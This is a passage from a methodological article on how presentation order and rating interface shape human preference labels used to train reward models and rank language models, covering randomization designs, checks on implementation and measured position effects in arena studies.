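# Presentation order and rating interface as causes of human preference labels, and what randomizing them achieves

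## What causes a preference label, and which causes can be randomized

A preference label is one person's recorded answer to the question of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. This person, the annotator, may be a paid worker or an ordinary user of a chat product. Developers of language models collect many of these labels to train reward models, which score responses as a stand-in for human preference, and to rank language models on public leaderboards.

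A preference label depends on the two responses and on how they are compared. One response appears first, on the left or at the top. The annotator sees both in some layout, reads some wording of the question, and answers on some rating scale, such as a forced choice, a choice with ties, seven grades, or a slider. Whoever collects the labels decides all of these conditions and can randomize them, that is, set them by a chance procedure with known probabilities, without changing either response. How much randomizing helps depends on how the label is produced.

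### One comparison, from prompt to score

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, let ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the resulting models. A visitor writes a question or draws one from a bank, and the software sends it to two of the models. Their answers appear side by side, and the models' names stay hidden until the visitor has voted. The visitor may ask follow-up questions before voting for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The organizers removed votes that came too fast for the voter to have read both answers, along with other noisy votes. This left 1,291 of 1,685 votes: 1,003 with a winner, 159 ties and 129 for "both are bad".

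Huang and colleagues used these labels to rate each model. They also gave each agent the comparisons involving its own model and three more days to train on what it had learned. One agent's model's median answer grew from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508. So anything that influences a label, for good or bad reasons, can affect both the ranking and the next version of the model.

Other collections use much the same procedure but differ in the details. RSI Arena copies the design of the public site described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). That site gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), the responses are browser games that AI coding agents built for the same task. A participant plays two of them in randomized order, and the agents' identities stay hidden until the software has stored the vote. Lambert (2026),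 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which a labeler converses with a model and picks between two answers. The labelers used an eight-point scale, and the researchers later converted the ratings to binary labels for training. Lambert adds that the effect of small changes in such interfaces is not well studied.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Both uses of the labels usually rest on one formula. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item *i* a score *r*ᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* to

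$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, written σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), so the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference of their scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so an analyst has to fix the scores by convention, for instance by making them sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

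Leaderboards stretch the scores onto a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds. A lead of 100 points then means odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance of winning. Real gaps are often much smaller. In RSI Arena the chip maker NVIDIA's own version of the model scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained model 1,161. Those 21 points correspond to a 53% chance. Two equally good models would produce the same 53% if one of them always stood first and the position effect were six percentage points. (The position effect is the change in the probability that annotators choose a response when it moves to the other position and nothing else changes.)

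On a leaderboard the items are the language models. In a reward model they are single responses, and the score comes from a network that reads the prompt *x* and the response *y*. Training lowers the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all the labels, which pushes the chosen response's score above that of the rejected one. Neither version has a term for position or interface. The rating formula in RSI Arena, for example, distinguishes the model on the left from the model on the right but gives no credit for being on the left. If annotators lean to the left, that habit ends up either in the scores or in the scatter around them, and the way the collectors assigned the positions decides which.

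The Bradley-Terry model gives each item one score, which implies one consistent order, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that votes in Chatbot Arena depart from the one-score rule, and links the departure to how similar the two models' answers are. The case for randomizing position follows from the causes of the label and does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

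### The arrows into the label

In a causal graph, a preference label has arrows pointing to it from five causes: the prompt, the pair of responses, the annotator, the position of each response and the interface. There are also arrows between some of these causes, because the prompt shapes the responses and, in a public arena, the annotator writes the prompt.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this last arrow can cause confounding. Medical experts ask about niche topics and get answers full of jargon, which they also like better than lay users would. Expertise is then a confounder, a common cause of the kind of text on the screen and the label, which makes the two go together even where neither affects the other. In a simulation with two groups of annotators, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, they let the group fully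 determine the type of prompt. Reward models trained on those data reached just under 55% accuracy when applying one group's criterion to the other group's prompts, barely better than guessing. They consider it the gold standard to allocate prompts and responses at random across a representative population, but collectors who rely on users' own prompts cannot do that.

The people collecting the labels can still randomize position. Without randomization, many factors may affect it. Suppose the software always puts a company's new model on the left, or puts whichever response finishes first at the top. Position then depends on which model wrote the response, and wins caused by a favoured position look like wins on merit. A reward model trained on such labels would give higher scores to whatever phrasing the model in the favoured position tends to use.

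If a coin flip decides which response appears first, the coin is the only cause of position. The coin has no connection with the prompt, the responses or the annotator, so no arrows run from those three into position. Position still affects the label, but it is now independent of the responses, so it cannot confound the comparison between them. The effect of position on the label is also unconfounded, because a common cause of the two would need an arrow into position. A collector can randomize the interface in the same way, but no interface is neutral, and the result is an average over the interfaces used.

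Potential outcomes, a notation from causal inference, make this exact. Fix a prompt and two responses, *a* and *b*. Let *Y*(*p*, *s*) be the answer an annotator would give if *a* appeared in position *p* under interface *s*, with 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. Each annotator has a value for both *Y*(1, *s*) and *Y*(2, *s*), but a single comparison reveals only one of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write the label as an outcome of the prompt and the two texts alone. In a footnote, they allow that people might systematically value the response on the left more highly, but note that most work rules this out by assuming a single reward function for both sides.

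Take 100 imaginary annotators, all using the same interface and a forced choice:

| Number of annotators | Choice if *a* is first | Choice if *a* is second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | *a* | *a* |
| 30 | *b* | *b* |
| 15 | *a* | *b* |
| 5 | *b* | *a* |

With *a* first, 65 of them choose it. With *a* second, 55 do. The position effect is ten percentage points. A collector who always puts *a* first records 65% and has no means of finding out from these labels that the other order would have given 55%. A collector who flips a coin for each annotator records 60% on average. Because the coin takes no account of which row of the table an annotator belongs to, the people who happen to see *a* first are a fair sample of all 100, and so are the people who see it second:

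$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \text{position } 1) = \Pr\big(Y(1,s) = 1\big),$$

and likewise for position 2. The labels therefore contain an estimate of the position effect as well.

### Why length and formatting are different

Length and formatting may bias votes, but they may also reflect the quality of an answer. In RSI Arena the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by the group behind Chatbot Arena, added the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry regression, and length had by far the largest coefficient. The same kind of adjustment in RSI Arena cuts the gap at the top from 21 points to 1. Which gap is nearer the truth depends on why long answers win, and that can't be determined from the votes. LMSYS called its own analysis "still observational", since a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also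 make it better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, had the same problem with some 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. A difference of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning when they fitted it together with other formatting, and with 11% higher odds once they added length and features of the language. They write that presentation may sway voters regardless of content, or better models may structure their answers better, and that telling these apart would require varying the presentation while holding the content fixed.

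It is easy to randomize position without changing anything else, but hard to do the same for a style attribute, meaning a property of the response text itself. Swapping two responses leaves their text unchanged, whereas shortening one produces a different response, which may be worse. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), for example, cutting answers to a target length also removed clarifying questions, hedges and enumerations. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite texts to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and found that it nearly always corrected typos too. Their remedy is to compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, so that both texts contain the unwanted edits. Their proof that this works needs two assumptions that randomizing position does not: that the unwanted edits do not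 depend on the direction of the rewriting, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else.

### What "neutralized" can mean

It is tempting to say that a collector who randomizes position has neutralized it. The word covers three different claims.

It may mean *balanced*, so that position no longer favours any response on average. Flipping a coin to decide which response appears first achieves this. If the 100 annotators had liked *a* and *b* equally, both responses would have gained equally, on average, from appearing first, and the expected result would have been 50%. A short run of flips can still put one response first more often than the other, which is one reason for the more careful ways of assigning positions.

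A win rate "corrected for position" may mean that someone has estimated the effect of order and subtracted it from the result. This takes a statistical model as well as randomized order. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI judges, language models that choose in place of human annotators, by adding a term for display order to the Bradley-Terry model. It also shows that subtracting the order term and averaging over both orders give different answers. For the 100 annotators the difference is negligible, 60.1% against 60.0%. It is larger for a pair whose scores differ by 2, if the order term adds 2 to the better response's log-odds of winning when it is first and subtracts 2 when it is second. The better response then wins 98% of the time from first place and 50% from second. Averaging over both orders gives 74%, while subtracting the order term gives 88%. Anyone who reports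 a corrected win rate should say which method they used.

Or it may mean *absent*: the label does not depend on position at all. No rule for assigning positions can achieve this. The data still include the 20 of 100 annotators who would have given the opposite answer if the coin had landed the other way. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) provides a real example in which positions were randomized but three AI judges all still favoured the second response, one of them more than 60% of the time. The human annotators in the same data chose the second response almost exactly half the time. This is weaker evidence that they were indifferent to position than it seems, because the figure would also be near 50% if someone had shuffled the order after they answered.

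Position can affect individual votes even when each position wins half the time. In the Compar:IA votes, the response labelled A won 49.94% of the time, which Zilinskas and colleagues interpreted as negligible position bias. The bias may well be negligible on average, but the same figure could arise if one voter in ten always chose the left response and another one in ten always chose the right.

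Randomization only balances presentation order and rating interface across the comparisons. It provides the data to estimate their effects by subtraction, but someone still has to do that calculation, and the annotators' habits don't change. Each label is still affected by the order and interface it was randomly assigned, and that effect adds noise to the training of a reward model that uses one label per pair.

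## Assigning responses to positions

There are four main ways to randomly assign responses to positions. From weakest to strongest, they are flipping a coin for each comparison, using each order equally often within each pair of models, showing the same two responses in opposite orders to different annotators, and showing them in both orders to the same annotator. The stronger procedures leave less to chance but need more planning or more labels.

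### A coin flip for every comparison

A coin flip suits a public website because the collector need not know how many annotators will come or which models they will compare. A copy of Chatbot Arena's code from about 2024 draws one model, then its opponent, and then a 0 or a 1 to decide which of them goes on the left. The last draw matters even though chance has already picked both models, because the first two draws follow different rules. A model listed as "deluxe-chat" had four strong models as preferred opponents, and whenever the code drew deluxe-chat first, it picked one of those four about half the time. None of the four had deluxe-chat as a preferred opponent. Without the final draw, deluxe-chat would have appeared on the left in most of its comparisons with them.

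Most recent collections report some form of random assignment. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two suggested code completions, one above the other, in random order. The same tool shows longer code edits side by side, and Arena, whose site hosts the leaderboard, says it randomizes the left and right panels. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), twelve annotators compared ways of placing an advertisement in a chatbot's answer and saw each pair in random left-right order. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students compared AI-written answers with real ones from online platforms, and the paper reports randomizing the order for each item.

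### Balanced blocks

Suppose models A and B are equally good, and the response on the left wins 53% of the time. Coin flips give neither model an advantage on average, but 100 flips rarely fall exactly 50 to 50. If A is on the left in a share *s* of the comparisons and the left side wins with probability *w*, A's expected win rate is

$$s\,w + (1-s)(1-w) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(s-\tfrac12\right)\left(w-\tfrac12\right).$$

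If A appears on the left 60 times and on the right 40 times, the formula gives 50.6%, an error of 0.6 percentage points. About one in 18 sets of 100 flips produces a split at least that uneven.

The same 60–40 split causes a much larger error when position has a stronger effect. Chi and colleagues report that users in Copilot Arena picked the first completion 86% of the time. With *w* at 86%, the error is 7.2 points, more than twice the lead between the top two models in RSI Arena.

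| Comparisons with A on the favoured side | A's apparent win rate if that side wins 53% | A's apparent win rate if that side wins 86% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 53.0% | 86.0% |
| 60 of 100 | 50.6% | 57.2% |
| 50 of 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Balanced blocks prevent the uneven splits. For each pair of models, the software makes a short list, say two slots with A on the left and two with B on the left. It shuffles the list, uses the slots in order and then makes a new list. The counts of the two orders never differ by more than two, however many labels come in.

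People who run tasting tests have randomized the order of samples for decades. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (1983), an international standard for comparing two foods or drinks, requires that the orders AB and BA appear equally often and be assigned to tasters at random. A later edition, which the European standards body reissued as CEN's *Sensory analysis* (2007), also recommends labelling the samples with random three-digit codes. Chatbot Arena's code, by contrast, always labels the model on the left "Model A", so any preference voters have for the letter A counts as part of the position effect.

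How much the blocks help depends on the strength of the position effect. With two equally good models and 100 labels, coin flips give A's win rate a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. With balanced orders, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{100}},$$

which is 4.99 points when the favoured side wins 53% and 3.5 points when it wins 86%. So at 53% blocks make almost no difference, while at 86% they are worth as much as doubling the number of labels. An analysis that adjusts for order can recover much of the same gain from coin-flip data.

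Blocks are also an easy precaution in small studies. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had reviewers judge 30 pairs of texts, one reviewer per pair, in random order. The study already balanced its sample so that each model and genre appeared in five cases. Thirty coin flips split 20 to 10 or worse about one time in ten, and a 20 to 10 split would produce an error of 12 points if the favoured side won 86%. Fixing the split at 15 to 15 would have prevented this error.

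Left and right positions have to be balanced within each pair of models, not just for each model overall. If A is always on the left against B, B against C, and C against A, and all three pairs are compared equally often, then every model is on the left half the time. Yet if the models are equally good and raters choose the left response 53% of the time, A appears to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

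Balance also has to hold among the votes. Copilot Arena served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, so perfect balance among the displays would have done little to guarantee balance among the votes. One remedy is to keep a slot open until a vote fills it. The software should still log displays that got no vote, because a higher abandonment rate for one order is a warning sign.

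### Both orders of the same two responses

Blocks balance position across many prompts, but any single pair of responses may still appear in only one order. This matters for reward models, which learn from individual pairs. A collector with several annotators per pair can show half of them one order and half the other.

Annotators can be divided equally between the two orders of a pair only if their number is even. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people judged each of 150 pairs, with the order randomized for each example, and the majority decided. If "for each example" means that all three saw the same order, the majority vote makes the position effect larger. When two responses are equally good and three annotators choose independently, a position that wins 53% of individual votes wins 54.5% of majority votes, and one that wins 86% of individual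 votes wins 95% of majority votes. Randomizing the order separately for each annotator is better, but three annotators still split two to one at best.

If each pair is labeled in both orders, 1,000 labels cover 500 distinct pairs instead of 1,000. Labeling 1,000 pairs once is usually better for ranking models, since position effects average out anyway and more prompts give a broader test. Labeling 500 pairs in both orders may be better when each pair's own label has to be right.

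In the earlier table, 20 of the 100 imaginary annotators changed their choice with the order, but no single comparison could identify them. Showing each annotator a swapped duplicate, the same comparison with the responses' positions exchanged, could identify them if the first answer did not influence the second. However, annotators may repeat their first choice because they remember the pair or want to look consistent, which would make the position effect seem smaller than it is.

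Waiting between judgments lets the memory of the first one fade, but people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same stored pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons (plus or minus about 11 points). A collector who swaps the order after three days and sees a third of the choices change therefore can't attribute those changes to position.

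In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings were highly stable, but this doesn't show that preference labels would be too. A similarity rating doesn't involve choosing one response over the other, so a habit of favouring the left can't affect it in the way it affects a preference.

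*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates the two kinds of change. For annotator *a*, it defines order consistency as

$$\text{Order}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,c_1) = r_a(x,c_2)\big],$$

the share of the repeated pairs *X* on which the annotator gives the same answer *r* under the two orders *c*₁ and *c*₂. The answer here has to name the response, not the side. Consistency over time is a separate measure. On the paper's interpretation, low consistency over time suggests that the annotator has no real opinion, while low order consistency suggests carelessness or settling for the first acceptable answer.

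To separate the effect of order from ordinary inconsistency, a collector needs to repeat some comparisons in the original order and others with the order swapped, after the same delay. If annotators reverse 32% of their choices when the order stays the same and 40% when it is swapped, order accounts for roughly the extra eight percentage points. The collector should also randomize which order each annotator sees first. According to *The Problem of Carryover Effects*, a textbook page, giving half the subjects each sequence controls for practice and fatigue as long as those effects are symmetric. It does not help if seeing AB first changes the later judgment differently from seeing BA first.

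An AI judge that starts each judgment afresh can't remember the earlier one, so running both orders only takes more computing time. Human raters are slower and more expensive, so a sensible compromise is to show them a small random sample of comparisons in both orders and randomize the order of the rest, by coin flip or in blocks.

### Three or more responses

Four responses can appear in 24 different orders. A Latin square picks four of them so that each response takes each position exactly once. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, a page from a statistics course, gives two examples:

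| Annotator | First square | Second square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B C D |
| 2 | B C D A | B D A C |
| 3 | C D A B | C A D B |
| 4 | D A B C | D C B A |

Both squares balance position, but in the first, three of the four annotators read B directly after A. If A is so good that whatever follows it looks weak, this lowers B's ratings most. Statisticians call this influence of one item on the next a carry-over effect. In the second square, each response comes directly after each of the others exactly once.

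Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, worked out how to build squares of the second kind. If the number of responses, *n*, is even, the square needs *n* orders, and if it is odd, 2*n*. Three responses therefore need all six possible orders, while five need only ten out of 120. For an even *n*, one method is to number the responses and write the first row as 1, 2, *n*, 3, *n* − 1 and so on. Adding one to every number gives the next row, with *n* + 1 counting as 1. The R function `williams`, described in R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs*, builds these designs automatically.

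*Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* (MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues, 1989) brought these squares into consumer taste tests. A fixed set of orders is exactly balanced only when the number of participants is a multiple of the number of orders. *Cyclic presentation order designs for consumer research* (Hasted, Buck and Wakeling, 2001) gives alternatives for odd numbers of samples that balance at twice as many group sizes, which helps when the number of participants is unpredictable, as it also is when labels are collected online.

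A balanced square still needs randomization. In *On Nearly Balanced Designs for Sensory Trials*, Kunert and Sailer (2004) worried that experimenters who adopted these designs would forget to randomize. The collector should randomly assign responses to letters and annotators to rows, which keeps the neighbours balanced. Shuffling the columns would destroy that balance. Kunert and Sailer proved that for suitable designs, including complete Latin squares, the usual analysis of ratings after this randomization gives unbiased estimates of the differences between responses and variance estimates that are correct on average, provided there is no carry-over.

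Carry-over leaves some bias even in a balanced square, because no response follows itself. Suppose reading A raises the next response's rating by 0.4 points and nothing else carries over. In a balanced square of four, B follows A for one annotator in four, so B's average rises by 0.1 points while A's does not change. A then scores 0.1 points lower relative to B than it should. Kunert and Sailer call these designs "no panacea" and advise experimenters to keep reducing carry-over by other means, such as a pause between samples.

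When all the responses are on the screen at once, annotators can read them in any order, so a design that balances which responses are adjacent may not balance the order in which annotators read them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a method for rating several translations together, handles order by shuffling and by letting annotators revise earlier answers. LLMAdBench instead split each set of four responses into six pairs. It shuffled the pairs for each annotator but never showed the same advertised product or company in two consecutive questions, which should reduce carry-over from one comparison to the next.

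### What goes wrong, and how to check

A common implementation mistake is to randomize the sides once per annotator or session instead of once per comparison. With twelve annotators, the number in LLMAdBench, randomizing per annotator gives only twelve random assignments, however many comparisons each person makes. Chance would split the annotators 8 to 4 or more unevenly 39% of the time, and the two groups might also differ in taste. Counting how often a given model was on the left for each annotator can reveal the mistake. Over 100 comparisons, the count should fall between 40 and 60 for about 96% of annotators, and a count of 0 or 100 means that the side never changed. Chatbot Arena's code keeps the sides fixed within a conversation, which is harmless if each conversation counts as one vote.

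Speed can also decide the order, because an interface that displays each response as soon as it is ready may put the faster model on top every time. Copilot Arena waits until both completions are finished before displaying them, and Arena does the same for code edits. Chi and colleagues found that users voted less often when completions took longer, so they chose faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Chatbot Arena's code assigns the sides before either model answers, but displays both answers as the models write them. This randomizes position but not timing. Logging how long each response took provides a check, because the faster one should be in the first position about half the time.

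Random number generators produce the same sequence whenever they start from the same seed. If the software resets the seed to the same value at the start of each session, all annotators get the same flip for their first comparison, the same flip for their second, and so on. A seed based on the prompt's identifier gives everyone who sees that prompt the same order. Before launch, a collector can run the assignment code 10,000 times, simulating new sessions; a given model should appear on the left between 49% and 51% of the time in about 95% of such tests. After launch, the same share is worth computing separately for first comparisons, second comparisons and so on, and for each prompt with many annotators. Two sessions of 20 comparisons should have identical sequences of flips by chance only about once in a million.

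Dropping comparisons after the assignment can undo the randomization. Collectors often drop many comparisons. RSI Arena removed 394 of its 1,685 votes, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments. Some removals don't depend on position. Copilot Arena, for example, shows a single completion if the two are identical or one is empty, whatever order they would have appeared in. Filters based on the annotator's behaviour are riskier. Suppose some visitors read only the left response and vote for it, and the collector deletes every vote made in under ten seconds. These visitors take longer when the long response is on the left, so the filter keeps their votes for long responses and deletes their votes for short ones. This biases the remaining votes towards long responses, even though the filter uses only voting time.

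The collector can check whether the filter depends on position by comparing, for each pair of models, the share of comparisons dropped in each order. A clear difference means that it does, and the collector should then report the results with and without the filter. If dropped records are replaced, as LLMAdBench did in a second round for records that failed its attention checks, the new comparisons should get their order by the original rule.

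The simplest failure is not storing the positions. A file that contains only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response is enough to train a reward model, but not to check whether positions were balanced or to estimate the position effect. Chatbot Arena's code records the two models in left-right order along with the button the visitor pressed, and Copilot Arena logs which model was on top. A collector can test the log by rebuilding a few screens from it and comparing them with what annotators saw.

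A stored position can still be wrong. The software may record a swap that it never made, or swap the responses and then fail to map the annotator's "A" back to the right response. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which had an AI judge compare 1,200 pairs in both orders, automatically verified that the two texts had switched places in every reversed task. For human annotators, a question with a known answer provides a similar check, such as LLMAdBench's question about which version placed the advertisement earlier. If annotators get such questions right when the correct version is on one side and wrong when it is on the other, the fault is probably in the recording.

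## Measuring the position effect in human comparisons

Randomizing the order stops position from favouring either response, but it doesn't show how strongly annotators react to position. The size of that reaction determines whether balanced blocks are worth using and how reliable a label from a single showing is. Estimates from studies of human annotators range from about zero to 72 percentage points, partly because the effect itself varies and partly because the studies measured different things.

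### Counting wins and counting reversals

The simplest measure is *f*, the share of wins that go to the response in the first position. With random order and a forced choice, the position effect equals 2*f* − 1. The 2 appears because a response that moves from first to second place loses an advantage that its rival gains. The 100 imaginary annotators from the earlier table choose the first response 65% of the time when it is *a* and 45% of the time when it is *b*, so *f* is 55% and the position effect is 10 percentage points.

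If annotators can declare ties, a collector can measure the position effect by subtracting the second position's share of all labels from the first's. With 37 wins for the first position, 33 for the second and 30 ties, moving a response from second to first place raises its chance of winning by four percentage points. Leaving out the ties gives an *f* of 52.9%, which describes only the comparisons that had a winner.

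Both calculations need balanced order among the comparisons that people judged. In *PerSo* (2026), people and language models chose between two persuaders, and the correct answer stood second in most of the comparisons that the people saw. Anyone who chooses well then seems to lean towards the second position. Suppose the correct answer is second in 80% of comparisons and people find it 75% of the time wherever it stands. Even with no position effect, they pick the first option only 35% of the time. A collector can correct for the imbalance by computing *f* separately for the comparisons with the correct answer first (75%) and second (25%), then averaging the two with equal weight.

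Swapped duplicates provide another measure, swap consistency, which is the share of verdicts that survive the swap. Under a forced choice, an annotator who sees both orders can stay with one response, choose the first position twice or choose the second position twice. If *F* and *L* are the shares of duplicates with two choices of the first and of the last position, then

$$\text{swap consistency} = 1-F-L, \qquad \text{position effect} = F-L.$$

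Among the 100 imaginary annotators, *F* is 15% and *L* is 5%, so consistency is 80% and the position effect is again ten points.

Swap consistency also falls when people change their minds. Someone who guesses every time has an *F* and an *L* of 25% each and a consistency of 50%, even with no position effect. Some duplicates therefore have to repeat the original order as a control. The difference *F* − *L* does not need this control, because ordinary inconsistency adds equally to both.

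The control reveals something that *F* − *L* can miss. Let *p*₁ be the chance that an annotator chooses *a* when it is first and *p*₂ the chance when it is second, and suppose that earlier answers do not influence later ones. Swapping the order then produces more reversals than repeating it, by

$$\underbrace{p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2}_{\text{order swapped}}-\underbrace{\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}_{\text{order repeated}}=(p_1-p_2)^2 .$$

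The extra reversals from swapping equal the squared position effect, averaged over annotators and pairs. If one annotator in ten always chooses the left response and another one in ten always chooses the right, *F* − *L* is zero, but swapping adds 20 percentage points of reversals. If instead every annotator leans left by ten points on every pair, *F* − *L* is ten points, but swapping adds only one point of reversals. High swap consistency is therefore weak evidence against a small lean that everyone shares. Reporting *F*, *L* and the reversal rate under repeated order covers both cases.

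Two consistency rates are comparable only if both studies offered ties and counted them the same way. *LLMAdBench*, which ran its swap test on AI judges, counts a change from a win to a tie as an error, just like a full reversal.

### How many labels it takes

To detect a first-position share *f* with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a collector needs about

$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{f(1-f)}\big)^2}{(f-0.5)^2}$$

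labels that name a winner. Power is the chance that the test finds the effect if it exists.

| First position's share of wins | Position effect | Labels with a winner needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 points | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4 points | 4,900 |
| 53% | 6 points | 2,200 |
| 55% | 10 points | 780 |
| 86% | 72 points | 13 |

A study with a few hundred labels can rule out a position effect as large as Copilot Arena's, but not one of 53%, which would match the lead at the top of RSI Arena.

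Ties and repeat voters increase the number of labels needed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes in Chatbot Arena's public log. Of these, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were for "both are bad". At those rates, a collector needs about 7,600 votes to get 4,900 wins. The formula also assumes that all labels are independent, but the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in their main sample. If each annotator gives 20 labels, and personal habits create a correlation of 0.05 between any two of an annotator's labels, the collector needs 1.95 times as many labels. To calculate a confidence interval, the analyst should then resample whole annotators instead of single labels.

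Showing each pair in both orders can require far fewer labels than showing it once, because the difference in quality between the responses largely cancels out. The number of pairs needed is roughly 7.85 × (*F* + *L*) / (*F* − *L*)², where *F* and *L* are the shares of pairs in which the rater picks the first or the last response both times. If 10% of verdicts change with the order, detecting a four-point effect takes about 490 pairs, or 980 labels instead of 4,900. The saving disappears if half the verdicts change, and it can also be lost if the same person judges both versions and remembers the first.

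### What studies of human annotators have found

The largest effect comes from Copilot Arena, which stacks its code completions vertically. In a 2024 post on roughly the first 10,000 votes, Arena reported that 82% of accepted completions were the top one. In their 2025 paper, Chi and colleagues reported 86%, based on votes from 1,642 users. These shares give position effects of 64 and 72 points. Chance can't explain effects this large. Even if each user counted as a single observation, the margin of error on the 86% would be under two points.

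*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) found far less sensitivity to order. Native speakers of ten Indian languages used their phones to compare answers from 30 models. For each language, the researchers paired every model with every other on 20 prompts and put each model in both positions equally often. They then repeated 10% of the comparisons, about 1,970, with the responses swapped. Three annotators judged each comparison and could call it a tie. On average, more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and the verdicts overall did not particularly favour either option.

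Watts and colleagues conclude that position bias was very low, but the consistency rate alone doesn't establish this. If fewer than 10% of verdicts change when the order is swapped, the position effect could still be nearly ten points, with the first position winning almost 55% of the time. The even split between the options makes an average effect that large unlikely, but some people could still favor the first position while others favor the second.

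The figure may also overstate how consistent individual annotators are, since the study settled each comparison by majority vote. Suppose three annotators each independently favour the same response with 90% probability, regardless of order. One annotator's verdicts in the two orders would agree 82% of the time, but the majority verdicts would agree about 95% of the time. Anyone who collects only one label per pair should expect consistency closer to that of a single annotator.

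In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured individual verdicts. They recruited 75 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and divided them into groups of three. Each worker judged 15 pairs of answers to one question in both orders and had to choose a winner every time. The study's 750 pairs are therefore 375 different pairs, each shown in two orders, and three workers judged each display.

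The resulting human score for order bias is 0.20. This is the share of pairs on which workers chose the same position in both orders, for whichever position had the higher share. Koo and colleagues take it as a sign that people are biased by order, though less than AI evaluators such as Vicuna, which scored 0.32. But choosing at random would produce 0.25, so 0.20 is not evidence of a position effect by itself. The size of the effect also depends on the share for the other position, which the score leaves out. If that share was also 0.20, there was no average position effect, and workers kept the same verdict after the swap on 60% of pairs. If it was zero, the position effect was 20 points, and they kept the same verdict on 80%. The workers made 1,125 such paired judgments, enough to tell these cases apart easily.

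For side-by-side chat, the most precise figure comes from Compar:IA, where response A had a win rate of 49.94%. If the votes are independent, the margin of error is about 0.26 points, which would limit the average position effect to well under one point. Zilinskas and colleagues found similar rates in each of the site's four modes, from 49.6% to 50.7%, but they call the even split consistent with the "balanced construction" of the data release. The split measures a position effect only if A was always on the same side of the screen, and the people who prepared the release may have shuffled the labels.

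Such shuffling does happen, and it accounts for the near-even human split in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*.

Chatbot Arena's public log could provide a better test. Roughly 1.15 million of its votes, about 64%, have a winner, so a count of left and right wins would have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points before allowing for repeat voters. Chen and colleagues used the log to study changes in voters' standards, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* used it to compare related models, but neither compared left with right. The count would work only if the released file still lists the models in screen order, which would need to be confirmed first.

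It would also be wise to calculate the share of wins on the left separately for each month. For pairs of unchanged models, Chen and colleagues found that votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month while votes with a winner fell by 1.62. The set of comparisons that produced a winner therefore changed over time, which could change the share of wins on the left even if voters' habits stayed the same.

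| Study | Task | Reported result | Average position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | Accept one of two stacked code completions | Top one accepted 82% of the time | 64 points |
| Chi and colleagues, 2025 | The same | Top one accepted 86% of the time | 72 points |
| Watts and colleagues, 2024 | Compare two answers, ties allowed | Over 90% of verdicts survive a swap | Under 10 points in either direction |
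| Koo and colleagues, 2023 | Choose one of two answers | Same position chosen twice in 20% of pairs | 0 to 20 points, direction unknown |
| Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026 | Compare two chat answers | Response A wins 49.94% | Under 1 point, if A is a fixed side |

### Why annotators favour a position

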